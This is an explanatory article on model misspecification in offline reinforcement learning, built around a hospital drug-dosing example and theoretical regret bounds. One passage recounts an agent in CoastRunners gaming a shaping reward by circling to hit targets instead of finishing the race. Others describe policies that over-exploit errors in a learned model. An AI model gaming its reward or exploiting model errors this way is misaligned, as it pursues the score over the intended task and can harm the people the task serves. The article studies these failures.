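# Model Misspecification in Offline Reinforcement Learning: The Safety Risk, and What Model Capacity and Priors Do About It

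## Learning a policy from logged data, and the assumption behind it

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. A program observes a situation, acts, receives a score, and then faces a new situation that depends partly on its action. It usually learns by trial and error. In offline reinforcement learning, the program must instead learn a good way of acting using only a fixed record of decisions made by people or other programs and what followed them. Older papers call this "batch reinforcement learning".

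Nearly all such methods rely on a parametric model, which is a formula or neural network with adjustable numbers called parameters. Fitting the model means choosing the parameters that best match the logged data. Sometimes no choice of parameters matches the truth. The model is then misspecified, and a program that plans with it can choose a harmful policy while predicting a good result. Researchers most often propose larger models or better prior knowledge as the remedy.

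### A hospital's treatment records

*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), a tutorial that much later work builds on, uses medical treatment as one of its examples. Suppose a ward treats dangerously low blood pressure with a drug, and a doctor resets the dose every hour. The ward has kept the charts of several thousand past patients. The standard terms apply to this example as follows.

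- The state is what the chart shows at a given hour, such as blood pressure, heart rate and the dose already running.
- The action is the dose for the next hour.
- The reward is a number that scores the result. Somebody has to choose it. Here an hour in the safe pressure range earns 1 and any other hour earns 0.
- The dynamics are the probabilities of each possible next state, given the present state and the dose. Nobody observes these probabilities. The charts show only what happened to particular patients.
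- A policy is a rule that picks a dose, given the current state or the whole chart so far.

The return is the total reward over a patient's stay, with later rewards counting for less. A discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a patient who is safe in the first and third hours but not the second has a return of 1 + 0 + 0.81 = 1.81. A patient who is safe only in the second and third has 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71. The aim is to find a policy with the highest expected return, which is the average return over all the ways a stay could go. A policy's regret is the difference between that highest expected return and its own. If the best possible dosing rule would average 8.0 and the learned rule averages 6.5, the regret is 1.5. The ward's staff cannot compute the regret because they do not know the best rule.

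The charts as a whole are the logged data, and the doctors' habits of prescribing are the behaviour policy that produced them.

### What changes without trial and error

An online learner on this ward would try doses on patients and observe the results. Levine and colleagues rule this out for a half-trained policy. In many other fields, engineers train the policy in a simulator instead, but Jiang and Xie (2025) point out in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* that an accurate simulator is hard to build when the environment includes people. Without one, an online learner has to train on real patients, and it makes its worst choices early, when it has the least data.

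Offline learning spares patients those experiments. But a policy that copied the doctors would do only about as well as they did, so a better policy must sometimes choose a different dose. The charts do not record what would have happened with that dose, so the program has to infer it.

Suppose the program has come to overestimate how well high doses work in elderly patients. Online, it would prescribe high doses to those patients, their blood pressure would overshoot, and the estimate would come down. Seeing the failure would not by itself supply a better model, but somebody would know that something was wrong. Offline, the same overestimate makes the policy favour high doses, but the program never sees how patients respond to them, so the error lasts until the hospital uses the policy. Levine and colleagues describe how errors that acting would correct instead build up from one round of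 training to the next.

Their tutorial gives two pieces of evidence for how much the missing feedback matters. QT-Opt, a robot-grasping system, learned effective grasps from about 500,000 logged attempts, but some further practice on the real task still improved it considerably. The second is a theoretical result from Ross and colleagues in 2011 for an easier problem than the ward's, in which the record includes the correct action for every logged situation. If a policy trained on that record errs in a fraction ε of the logged situations and then makes H decisions in a row, the best available bound on its expected number of mistakes is H²ε, ignoring a constant. If the learner can instead collect labels in the situations that its own policy reaches, the bound falls to Hε. With an error rate of one in a hundred and a hundred decisions, the first bound is 100 mistakes, which is the total number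 of decisions and so rules out nothing, and the second is 1. Both are worst-case figures. The bounds differ because one wrong action can lead to situations that are not in the record, where further wrong actions become likely.

Much published work on offline methods is not strictly offline. Fellows, Wibault and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning*, observe that researchers commonly tune their algorithms' settings by running candidate policies in the real task, often without documenting how much. On four simulated control tasks, a state-of-the-art online tuning method needed between 5,000 and 36,000 extra samples of interaction to match the settings that their own method had picked from logged data alone. Such samples are easy to collect in a simulator, but collecting them in a hospital would mean trying candidate policies on patients.

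Researchers also disagree about whether learning should stop at deployment. In *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026) sum up the classical approach as "learn once, deploy as-is" and argue that a policy should still be able to explore and correct itself once it is in use. Mistaken beliefs would then be corrected sooner, but this would not help the first patients, who would be treated under the policy learned from the logged data alone.

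### Two routes from the records to a policy

The first route is model-based. The program fits a dynamics model, which predicts the next state from the present state and the dose, and then searches for the policy that does best on simulated patients inside that model. A very simple dynamics model for the ward would be

next pressure = a + b × present pressure + c × dose + random noise.

The program usually fits the formula by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values of a, b, c and the noise size that make the recorded next pressures most probable. The model class is the set of all functions the formula can express as its parameters vary. In every function in this class, each extra unit of drug raises the expected pressure by the same amount c, regardless of the patient or how high the dose already is. This will be true of the fitted model however many charts the program uses. Practical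 systems replace the formula with neural networks, which often output a mean and a variance for each predicted quantity. Their model classes are far larger but still limited. If the charts contain no usable score, the program also has to fit a reward model, a learned predictor of how good an outcome is, which has its own limited model class.

In the second route, the program estimates a value for each pair of state and dose without simulating patients. This value is the expected return from giving that dose now and following the policy afterwards. Values satisfy the Bellman equation, in which the value of a dose now equals the reward now plus γ times the expected value of the state one hour later. Fitted Q-evaluation, a standard algorithm, turns this equation into a series of ordinary regressions. It starts from an arbitrary guess at the values, computes for each recorded hour the reward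 plus γ times the guessed value of the next hour, fits a new value function to those targets, and repeats. Here the parametric class is the set of value functions that the program can fit.

Importance sampling scores policies directly from the charts, without a model of dynamics or values. It weights the return of each recorded stay by how much more likely the new policy was than the doctors to make the same sequence of choices. Only the class of policies under comparison then matters. But the weights multiply from hour to hour. If doctors chose between two doses by tossing a coin each hour, and the new policy always made one definite choice, a stay that agreed with the policy for 24 hours would get a weight of 2²⁴, about 16.8 million, and only about one stay in 16.8 million would agree for that long. Jiang and Xie call this the curse of horizon. The method works well for single decisions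 and for policies very close to the doctors' own. For long treatments it needs impossible amounts of data, which is why researchers accept assumptions about dynamics or values.

### Coverage and beliefs

Whichever method the ward uses, the result depends on coverage, which is how well the logged data include the states and doses that would occur under the new policy. A common measure is the density ratio, a situation's frequency under the new policy divided by its frequency in the data. If high doses in elderly patients make up 0.5% of the recorded hours and would make up 20% under the new policy, the ratio is 40. If doctors never gave such doses but the new policy would, the ratio is infinite. The largest ratio over all situations is called the concentrability coefficient. An online learner can improve its coverage by exploring, whereas an offline learner has only the data from the doctors'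 past decisions. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025), a survey of theoretical guarantees, treats this difference as central to the subject.

When coverage is thin, many hypotheses about how patients respond fit the charts equally well. Bayesian methods make this explicit by treating each setting of the model's parameters as one hypothesis. The prior assigns a degree of belief to each hypothesis before anyone looks at the charts, and it can include a pharmacologist's knowledge of the drug. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior belief by the probability of the recorded data under that hypothesis, then rescales the results to sum to one, which gives the posterior. Computing the posterior exactly is infeasible for neural networks, so Fellows and colleagues, like many others, approximate it with an ensemble. They train several copies of the network, all in the same model class,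 from different random starting points and use the spread of the copies' predictions to approximate the posterior. Wide disagreement about a dose signals epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge rather than chance variation between patients.

A program can use this uncertainty in two main ways. It can plan against a model close to the worst one the data allow, which is called pessimism, or it can plan for the whole posterior at once. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) contrasts these two approaches.

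### Realizability

Realizability is the assumption that the model class contains the truth. For model-based methods, this means that some parameter setting exactly matches the real probabilities of what happens to patients. For value-based methods, it means that some function in the class equals the true value function.

Theorists assume it because it lets them promise that more data will bring the error down to zero. The argument for the model-based route, in Jiang and Xie's version, takes three steps. Suppose the class contains K candidate models, one of them true, the logged data contain n independent records, and the reward function is known. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the best-fitting candidate has an average squared prediction error over the logged situations of at most about log(K/δ)/n. Next, the new policy meets situations in other proportions than the log does, and correcting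 for this multiplies the squared error by at most C, the largest density ratio. Finally, errors in predicting single hours add up over a stay. Writing V for the largest possible return, the three steps together give, up to a constant factor,

error in predicted return ≤ V/(1 − γ) × √(C × log(K/δ) / n).

Quadrupling the data halves the bound, and a density ratio of 100 requires 100 times as much data as a ratio of 1 to reach the same bound. The right-hand side has no other terms, so enough data can make the error arbitrarily small. The first step of the argument relies on realizability. If the true dynamics are not among the K candidates, the bound also includes the distance from the true dynamics to the nearest candidate, which remains however large n is.

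For value-based methods, this assumption is not enough. Jiang and Xie restate a 1996 result by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy that fitted Q-evaluation can diverge even with infinite data, exact fitting and a one-parameter class that contains the true value function. This can happen because each regression in the method's series has its own target, and the class has to contain all of these targets as well as the true value function. This stronger requirement is called Bellman completeness, and adding functions to a class can break it.

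Realizability does not make up for missing data either. According to *A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to the theory, even strong assumptions about the function class cannot guarantee efficient learning if coverage is too limited. Foster and Krishnamurthy (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, proved that value-based methods need either restrictive coverage conditions or stronger assumptions about the function class than ordinary supervised learning does.

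Much less is settled about what happens when realizability fails. Some analyses do allow for it. Jiang and Xie note that theorists can let the class miss the truth by some amount and carry that amount through to the final bound, and Fellows and colleagues extend their regret analysis to misspecified models. Steier's claim that existing guarantees assume realizability exactly is therefore too sweeping. It is harder to dispute Steier's other claim, that offline learning under misspecification "remains poorly understood", because a bound with an extra term for the miss gives the ward little help if nobody can say how large the term is. More specifically, Steier complains that nobody has sharply characterised how approximation error, shortage of data and poor coverage trade off, at least for algorithms that run in reasonable time.

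### The safety argument

The case for treating misspecification as a safety problem, and not only as a source of lower scores, combines five premises.

1. The model class excludes the truth. No setting of the parameters gives the real dynamics, or the real reward. Standard fitting then returns the member of the class closest to the truth on average, as *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) describes for dynamics models.
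2. The fitted model errs where the optimised policy goes. Its mistakes fall on the states and actions that the new policy seeks out, and they make those actions look better than they are.
3. Nothing corrects the error before deployment. The learner cannot try the policy, so no contrary evidence arrives.
4. Offline checks do not reveal the error. The tests that the developers can run on logged data come out well, and the ensemble shows no unusual disagreement.
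5. Failure is costly. The policy controls something like a drug dose, where a bad decision can injure or kill before anyone steps in.

If all five hold, a hospital can install a dosing rule that has passed every available test and that harms patients from the first day. Each is necessary. For instance, a wrong model does no damage if its errors lie in situations the policy never enters, and if a check of the old charts would expose an error, the hospital can still act on it in time.

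## What model misspecification is, and what it is not

No formula predicts every patient exactly, so almost every model class excludes the truth in the strict sense. It is more useful to ask how far the closest model in the class is from the truth. That depends on how we measure distance and which situations count most.

### A straight line fitted to a curved response

Suppose we hold the present pressure in the ward's formula fixed, so that only the dose matters. In reality, a dose of x units raises blood pressure over the next hour by x² mmHg (millimetres of mercury) on average, and individual patients vary around that average with a standard deviation of 5 mmHg. The model class has the correct noise distribution but can represent the average rise only as a straight-line function of dose.

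In the charts, doctors gave doses of 1, 2 and 3 units equally often, and the true average rises were 1, 4 and 9 mmHg. With unlimited records, fitting gives

predicted rise = 4 × dose − 3.33.

At the three recorded doses, this line is off by at most 0.67 mmHg, which is hard to detect when the noise is 5 mmHg. At 5 units, it predicts a rise of 16.7 mmHg, but the true rise is 25 mmHg.

Suppose a new policy gives 3, 4 and 5 units equally often. The straight line that best fits those doses is 8 × dose − 15.33, which is twice as steep. Each line is the best-in-class model for its own mix of doses. If the class also included curves with a squared term, it would contain the truth, and the best curve would be the same for both mixes.

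*Models as Approximations — Part II* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2016) turns this contrast into a definition. A fitted quantity, such as a slope, is well specified if its ideal value does not depend on the distribution of the inputs. Textbook regression treats the inputs as fixed and ignores their distribution, a habit that *Assumption Lean Regression* (2018) calls "perilous under misspecification". *Models as Approximations, Part I* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2014) traces work on the problem back to papers by Cox in the early 1960s and Halbert White's systematic work in the 1980s.

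Their definition also allows a model to be well specified for one quantity and misspecified for another. A slope is well specified whenever the true average is a straight line, even if the model gets the noise wrong. That would be only partly reassuring for the ward, because the reward depends on whether the pressure lands in the safe range, and the noise affects how often it does.

### Measuring the distance

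Fellows and colleagues define the misspecification error for a dynamics and reward model as

ε_miss = min over θ of E[ KL( P*(s, a) ‖ P(s, a, θ) ) ].

Here θ is a setting of the parameters, P*(s, a) is the true distribution of the reward and next state after action a in state s, and P(s, a, θ) is the model's version of that distribution. E is an average over states and actions. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the true probability to the model's probability, averaged over outcomes drawn from the true distribution. It is zero only when the two distributions agree. The θ that achieves the minimum gives the best-in-class model. Maximum likelihood would pick the same θ with unlimited data, provided states and actions appeared in the data in the same proportions as in the average E.

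When the truth and the model are both Gaussian with the same noise variance, the divergence is the squared gap between their means divided by twice that variance. In the dose example, twice the variance is 50. The best line for the recorded doses has an average squared gap of 0.22 from the truth, so the misspecification error under the log's weighting is 0.22/50 = 0.0044.

Other authors use total variation, which is the largest difference, over all events, between an event's true probability and its probability under the model. Suppose a dose makes 10% of patients collapse and the model puts the figure at 1%. The total variation is 0.09 and the divergence is 0.14. If the model instead gives collapse a probability of zero, total variation rises only to 0.10, but the divergence becomes infinite. Fellows and colleagues use an inequality under which a small divergence guarantees a small total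 variation, but not the reverse.

Both measures are incomplete for safety purposes because neither accounts for how much an outcome matters. If a fatal reaction occurs in one patient in 1,000 and the model predicts one in 10,000, the divergence is only 0.0014, about a third of the figure for the harmless-looking straight line.

### Which situations count

The strictest option is worst-case (uniform) error, which requires one model to be close to the truth for every state and action. Over doses 1 to 5, the line with the smallest worst-case error is 6 × dose − 7, which is off by up to 2 mmHg. In a realistic problem, this requirement covers many situations that no sensible policy would enter.

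Li and Yang (2023), in *On the Model-Misspecification in Reinforcement Learning*, relax this requirement for online learning. They still require a single model, but its error only has to be small on average over the states each policy visits. The model may be badly wrong in a state that no policy reaches often.

Dong, Flet-Berliac and colleagues (2022), in *Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Local Misspecification*, go further and let each policy have its own best model, measuring total variation only on the states and actions that policy visits. In their example, an agent chooses one of several rooms, and in room number i only action number i leads to the reward. Every model in the class has to treat all the rooms alike. A model in which action 3 always works is correct for the policy "enter room 3, take action 3", so the misspecification error for that policy is zero, but the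 same model is wrong about action 3 in every other room. A planner using it has no basis for choosing between the rooms, so it picks one at random and takes action 3. With ten rooms, it obtains on average a tenth of the best possible return, even with unlimited data on every room and action.

So a model class can contain a perfect model for each good policy but no single model that is safe to plan with. A report of a small misspecification error therefore needs to specify the policy it applies to.

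Fellows and colleagues also average over the situations that a policy would visit. Their weights simplify to (1 − γ)γᵗ for hour t, counting from zero. With γ = 0.9, the first hour gets 10% of the weight and the hour one day later gets about 0.8%. Ordinary fitting instead weights each situation by how often it appears in the log. The convergence proof by Fellows and colleagues assumes, in effect, that the logged data follow the policy's own distribution, which removes the difference. In practice, they estimate the model's error on the logged data.

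In the dose example, the misspecification error under the new policy's weighting is again 0.0044, because the steeper line fits doses 3 to 5 well. But the ward's program fits the shallower line to the charts, and that line's average divergence on the policy's doses is 0.54, about 120 times as large. A small ε_miss under the policy's weighting therefore shows that the class contains a good model, but not that fitting to the log will find it.

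### Misspecification, estimation and coverage error

The dose example gives exact values for the three sources of error that Steier names. Each value is an average squared error, in mmHg², over the new policy's doses of 3, 4 and 5 units.

- Misspecification error is what remains with the best model in the class for those doses.
- Coverage error is the extra error from fitting to the log's mix of doses instead of the policy's.
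- Estimation error is the extra error from having a limited number of records.

| Model class | Doses in the log, equally often | Misspecification | Coverage | Estimation, 90 records | Estimation, 9,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight lines | 1, 2, 3 | 0.22 | 26.67 | 2.22 | 0.02 |
| Straight lines | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0.22 | 2.78 | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| Curves with a squared term | 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 0 | 35.83 | 0.36 |

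More records of the same kind reduce only the estimation error. With 9,000 charts, the straight line in the first row still has an error of 26.9, and more charts of the same kind would remove almost none of it. Records at higher doses reduce the coverage error, but the misspecification error of 0.22 remains even with a perfectly matched log.

When the model class is right, poor coverage still causes error, but the error shrinks toward zero as records are added. The curves in the last row have to extrapolate from doses 1 to 3, which magnifies the noise, so they do worse than the straight line with 90 records. With 9,000 records they do far better.

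The parts also affect one another. Steier observes that misspecification changes which states matter for coverage, and that poor coverage amplifies misspecification. The first and last rows of the table show this amplification. They use the same log, but the coverage error of 26.67 appears only when the class is wrong. If the ward then optimises its policy against the wrong line, the preferred doses change, and so does the coverage the policy needs. So nobody can fix the three numbers in advance and add them up.

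### Faults that resemble misspecification

A wrong prior over a correct class can do as much damage at first. Fellows and colleagues note that a strong and badly mistaken prior can push regret to its maximum. But data can correct a wrong prior, unlike a misspecified class. Suppose the ward uses the curves with a squared term, whose true coefficient is 1, but starts by believing it is 0, give or take 0.1. With doses 1 to 3 in the log, the estimate would average about 0.01 after 90 records, 0.44 after 9,000 and 0.99 after 900,000. If the prior gives the true value a probability of exactly zero, however, no amount of data can raise that probability, and the prior has in effect created a misspecified class.

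Optimisation can also fail. Training may not find a good model that the class contains, or the planner may not find the best policy for the model it has. In their analysis, Fellows and colleagues give the planner's failure a separate term from ε_miss. Longer training or a better search can reduce these failures, but neither changes the misspecification error, which is defined by the best parameters rather than those that training found.

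"Misspecified" is also commonly used to describe a reward that people designed badly. The usual example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, players earn points by hitting targets along the course. A trained agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and never needed to finish the race, yet it scored on average 20% more than human players. DeepMind (2020) explains that the points for hitting targets were a shaping reward, given along the way to make learning easier, and that they changed which policy was best.

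The agent in that story pursued the score it was given, and it would have gone to the same lagoon even with a perfect model of the game. The failure therefore does not require a model that cannot represent the truth. On the ward, the equivalent would be a score that counted hours in the safe range but left out some other injury caused by high doses. A learned reward model, however, can be misspecified in the sense used here.

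Finally, the data may be insufficient to distinguish good models from bad ones, which statisticians call non-identifiability. Suppose the charts contain only doses of 1 and 2 units. The true curve passes through the average rises of 1 and 4, but so do the straight line 3 × dose − 2 and infinitely many other curves. At 5 units, the true value is 25 and the line predicts 13. The class contains the true curve, but the line fits the records equally well. More charts at the same two doses would not help, but charts at a third dose would settle the matter. Some non-identifiability is harmless. For example, swapping two hidden units in a neural network changes the parameters but not the predictions.

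### Hard cases

#### A one-peaked model of a forked outcome

Many dynamics models, including those Fellows and colleagues use, output a Gaussian, which has a single peak. Suppose that an hour after a certain dose, half of the patients are at about 55 mmHg and the other half at about 95, with a spread of 2 mmHg around each value, and the safe range is 65 to 85. The best-fitting Gaussian has its peak at 75 and a standard deviation of about 20. Under this Gaussian, a patient has a 38% chance of being in the safe range, when in fact almost no patients are.

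The model's distribution is misspecified, with a divergence of about 1.6, but its average is exactly right. The definition of Buja and colleagues allows the average to be well specified when the distribution is not. This matters in practice because Fellows and colleagues derive an error measure for Gaussian models that compares only the true and predicted averages, scaled by the noise. Their derivation assumes the true distribution is also Gaussian. For this fork, the measure would give an error of zero.

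#### A missing variable

Suppose half the patients are sensitive to the drug and half are resistant. The same dose raises blood pressure by 20 mmHg in sensitive patients and by 4 mmHg in resistant ones. Doctors could tell the two groups apart at the bedside but did not record the difference, and 90% of the patients who received this dose were resistant. The average rise recorded in the charts is therefore 5.6 mmHg. A policy that gave the dose to everyone would produce an average rise of 12 mmHg.

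A flexible enough model can reproduce the 5.6 perfectly, so testing it on more charts from the same doctors would reveal no error, but it is still wrong for the new policy. The formal definition assumes that each recorded state and action has one true distribution P*(s, a). No such distribution exists here, because the response to a dose depends on who chose it and why. This can reasonably be called misspecification, but the wrong assumption is that the recorded state is sufficient, and a larger class of functions of that state would not correct it.

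#### A large network held back by regularisation

Regularisation means adding a penalty to the fitting criterion, usually to discourage large parameters. A huge network may have parameters that match the truth, but the penalty can steer training away from them. Buja and colleagues point out that a penalised criterion defines its own target even when it is fitted to the whole population rather than a sample.

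Suppose the ward in the dose example fits curves with a squared term to doses 1 to 3, and adds to the average squared error a penalty of 0.22 times the square of that term's coefficient. However many records the ward has, the fitted coefficient is then 0.5 instead of 1, and the predicted rise at 5 units is 20.8 instead of 25, so the fixed penalty acts like misspecification. If the ward instead shrinks the penalty towards zero as records accumulate, the coefficient approaches 1, and the penalty acts like a prior that the data eventually outweigh.

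Misspecification is harder to identify in real networks. Li and Yang note that deep networks can in principle approximate any function, but that their performance still depends on the training algorithm, dropout (randomly switching off units during training), normalisation and other engineering choices. Counting parameters is therefore not enough to tell whether a network is misspecified. The relevant class is the set of functions that the whole training procedure can reach as the data grow.

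## How a small modelling error becomes a bad policy

A wrong model does harm only through the decisions that people or programs base on it. One decision is enough to show how. Suppose for now that each patient on the ward receives a single dose of 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 units, and that the program predicts the benefit directly instead of blood pressure.

### One dose, chosen with a straight line

The true average benefit of a dose is

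benefit = 4 − (dose − 2)².

Too little of the drug leaves the pressure dangerously low and too much makes it overshoot, so the best dose is 2 units. The doctors were cautious, and the log contains doses 0, 1 and 2 equally often. Suppose there are enough records to know the average benefit of those three doses exactly. The model class is again the set of straight lines, and the best fit is

predicted benefit = 1/3 + 2 × dose.

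| Dose | Share of the log | True benefit | Predicted benefit | Prediction minus truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 0.33 | +0.33 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 3 | 2.33 | −0.67 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 4 | 4.33 | +0.33 |
| 3 | none | 3 | 6.33 | +3.33 |
| 4 | none | 0 | 8.33 | +8.33 |

On the logged doses, the line explains 92% of the variance in average benefit, and its errors average zero. A program that picks the dose with the highest predicted benefit will choose 4 units. The predicted benefit is 8.33, more than twice what any dose can achieve, but the actual benefit is 0. The doctors' own mix of doses gave an average benefit of 2.33, so patients would have been better off if the ward had kept it.

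The highest prediction can belong to a dose that works well or to one that the model overrates, and the program cannot tell which. The chosen dose must have a predicted benefit at least as high as that of the truly best dose. Rearranging that inequality gives

regret ≤ (overestimate at the chosen dose) − (overestimate at the best dose).

Here the right-hand side is 8.33 − 0.33 = 8, and the actual regret is 4. The formula does not include average accuracy. Suppose two models are exactly right about doses 0 to 3 but wrong about dose 4. The first predicts a benefit of −50 for dose 4. Its average error over the five doses is 10, yet the program correctly chooses 2 units. The second predicts a benefit of 4.1 for dose 4. Its average error is only 0.82, but the program chooses dose 4, which is worthless.

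The more policies a program searches through, the more it tends to overestimate the value of the one it picks, even if no single estimate is biased. Suppose the policies are equally good, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. If the program picks the policy with the highest estimate, it will overestimate that policy's value by about 1.5 on average when there are 10 policies, and by about 3.2 when there are 1,000.

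Whether the error leads to a bad policy also depends on which doses the program may consider. If the ward allowed only doses 0, 1 and 2, the program would choose 2 units using the same straight line. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable, relative to a set of policies, if it ranks some pair of them in the reverse of their true order. The straight line is not exploitable for doses 0 to 2, but it becomes exploitable when the ward adds dose 3, which the line ranks above dose 2 even though dose 3 is worse.

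The same paper proves that exploitation is almost unavoidable for large sets of policies. Suppose the set contains every policy, including those that change their behaviour over time, and some do better at the task than others. A model must then rank all of them exactly as reality does, rate them all the same, or reverse at least one pair. A model that misses only some of the differences between policies must therefore get at least one backwards. However, the theorem does not limit how small the reversed difference may be, and a reversal between two nearly equal policies would do patients very little harm.

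### Accurate models and poor control

Experiments on simulated control tasks show the same gap between accuracy and usefulness. Developers usually fit a dynamics model by maximum likelihood, but *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) found that a model's likelihood did not always correlate with how well the resulting controller performed. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) surveyed the later research and concluded that the correlation is often missing.

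*Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) explains why a more accurate model does not always produce a better policy. A policy may seek out the small fraction of states where an accurate model is wrong, or it may act in ways that never expose an inaccurate model's errors. The two invented models of dose 4 are the simplest examples of these two cases.

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) compares its cautious method with a baseline that has no safeguards, using simulated walking robots and logs of a million time steps. The baseline fits a dynamics model once and then keeps optimising a policy inside it. On three of the four robots, the policy's performance in the real task could fall quickly after a few hundred rounds of optimisation. The data and the model had not changed, so the further optimisation must have caused the decline. Kidambi and colleagues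 take this as a sign that the policy was over-exploiting the model.

Even so, this unprotected method scored about as well as two established offline algorithms. Optimising against an imperfect model can therefore produce real gains before losses. A developer who could test the policy in the real task would stop training when performance peaked, but an offline developer sees only the predicted return. The experiment does not show how much of the model's error came from misspecification and how much from limited data or coverage. A policy can exploit errors from any of these sources, but a larger log reduces only some of these errors.

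### How errors build up over a stay

On the real ward, the doctor resets the dose every hour, so the program has to forecast many hours ahead, using each prediction as the starting point for the next. In the ward's formula for the next pressure, a is the constant and b multiplies the present pressure. If the fitted a is 1 mmHg too high and everything else is correct, the forecast for the next hour is 1 mmHg too high. The error after 24 hours depends on b. With b = 0.5, each hour's error fades, and the total never exceeds 2 mmHg. With b = 1, the errors add up to 24 mmHg. With b = 1.1, as for an unstable patient whose pressure deviations tend to grow, the total is about 88 mmHg.

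More complex models can predict states that are impossible in the real environment. *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (Talvitie, 2018) gives the example of a simple shooting game, in which the model predicts each pixel of the next image from a small patch of pixels around it. The patch is too small to account for a bullet beneath a target, so when there is one, the predicted image contains a pattern that never occurs in the game. The model then has to predict the following image from that one, although logs of real play contain no example of what should come next.

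The standard result on how such errors add up is the simulation lemma, which *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits to Kearns and Singh (2002). Assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the program is given the reward function, and that, for every state and dose, the model's distribution over next states is within ε of the true one in total variation. The argument has three steps.

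1. Imagine a real patient and a simulated patient who start in the same state and receive doses under the same policy. The real and modelled distributions overlap by at least 1 − ε. We can therefore pair their random outcomes so that the two patients part with a probability of at most ε in each hour. After t hours, they have parted with a probability of at most tε.
2. As long as the patients are in the same state, they earn the same expected reward. Once they have parted, their rewards can differ by at most 1. The expected rewards in hour t therefore differ by at most tε.
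3. Discounting these differences and adding them over all hours gives

error in predicted return ≤ γε/(1 − γ)².

The largest possible return is 1/(1 − γ), so the error as a share of that maximum is at most γε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, which gives the program an effective horizon of about 100 hours, the multiplier is 99. A total variation of 0.1% per hour could therefore shift the predicted return by about 10% of its maximum. Errors in the reward function have a smaller effect, because a wrong reward in one hour does not change the patient's state in the next. The bound multiplies them by 1/(1 − γ) rather than by its square.

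*Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) uses a version for a fixed number of steps H, in which the distance between the real and simulated states is at most Hε or 1, whichever is smaller. The original lemma has no such cap. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that it overstates the error for this reason, since two patients cannot part with a probability above 1. They track the chance that the patients are still together, which is at least (1 − ε)ᵗ, and obtain

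error in predicted return ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε)).

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1%, the original lemma allows an error of 99 out of a possible 100, and the new bound allows 49.7.

The new bound cannot be improved without further assumptions, because Lobel and Parr construct a case that reaches it exactly. An equivalent case on the ward would be a dose that the model predicts will keep patients safe indefinitely, when in fact 1% of patients on it collapse each hour and never recover. The model predicts a return of 100, but the true return is 50.3. If another dose had a true and predicted return of 90, the program would still choose the dangerous one, and the regret would be about 40.

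These results concern the predicted return of one fixed policy. To bound regret, we can reuse the argument from the single-dose example. The program may overestimate the return of the policy it chooses and underestimate the return of the best one. The lemma limits each error, so the bound on regret is twice the bound on the prediction error. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* builds on Lobel and Parr's result to find a horizon within which a relaxed form of exploitation, defined with a tolerance, cannot occur.

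All of this assumes that the model is within ε of the truth for every state and dose, which nobody can check from a log with gaps. The 2022 survey gives a second version of the lemma that uses the model's average error over the logged situations. This version adds a term for how far the new policy departs from the one that produced the data. In the single-dose example, the average error on the log is small, but the added term is as large as it can be because the new policy always gives a dose that the doctors never gave.

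### The part that more data cannot remove

Fellows and colleagues bound regret in terms of the Kullback-Leibler divergence instead of total variation. They define the posterior information loss, I, as the average divergence between the true dynamics and rewards and those of a model drawn from the posterior. The average runs over the situations that a given policy would meet. Their Theorem 1 is

regret ≤ 2R × √(1 − exp(−I/(1 − γ))).

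R, the largest possible regret, is the gap between the highest and lowest rewards divided by 1 − γ. The term I is a maximum over all policies, including those that give doses missing from the log.

The proof begins like that of the simulation lemma. It bounds regret by twice the largest error in predicted return, and bounds that error by the total variation between real and simulated histories. The Bretagnolle-Huber inequality then bounds total variation by √(1 − exp(−KL)). The KL divergence between two whole histories is the sum of the divergences at each step, and averaging these sums over the discounted horizon gives I/(1 − γ).

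Theorem 3 extends this to misspecified models. For a model with d parameters and a large number N of records,

expected regret ≤ 2R × √(1 − exp(−C × (d²/N + ε_miss)/(1 − γ))) + ε_Bayes.

C is an unknown positive constant, ε_miss is the misspecification error, and ε_Bayes is the loss from imperfect planning. The formula follows the final line of the proof, with the planning term added back. The printed theorem has a different expression, in which the bound on regret would shrink as the model got worse.

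As N grows without limit, d²/N goes to zero. With perfect planning, what remains is

2R × √(1 − exp(−C × ε_miss/(1 − γ))).

For comparison, Fellows and colleagues quote the corresponding term from MOReL as

4γR/(1 − γ) × ε_TV,

where ε_TV is the model's error per step in total variation. With γ = 0.99, this term equals 396 × ε_TV × R, so it exceeds the maximum regret once the error passes about 0.25%. From that point on, the bound rules nothing out, since no policy can have a regret above R. If C is 1, the newer bound reaches R at an ε_miss of about 0.003 nats, a nat being the unit of divergence when the logarithm is natural. Setting C to 1 is reasonable because, in the proof, the posterior information loss itself tends to ε_miss as the data grow. If C were 10, the threshold would be ten times lower.

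The quoted MOReL term is twice as strict as the original. Kidambi and colleagues let rewards range from −R_max to R_max, which doubles the largest possible regret. Relative to that maximum, their term matches twice the simulation lemma's bound. The table shows the per-step error at which each bound reaches the maximum regret.

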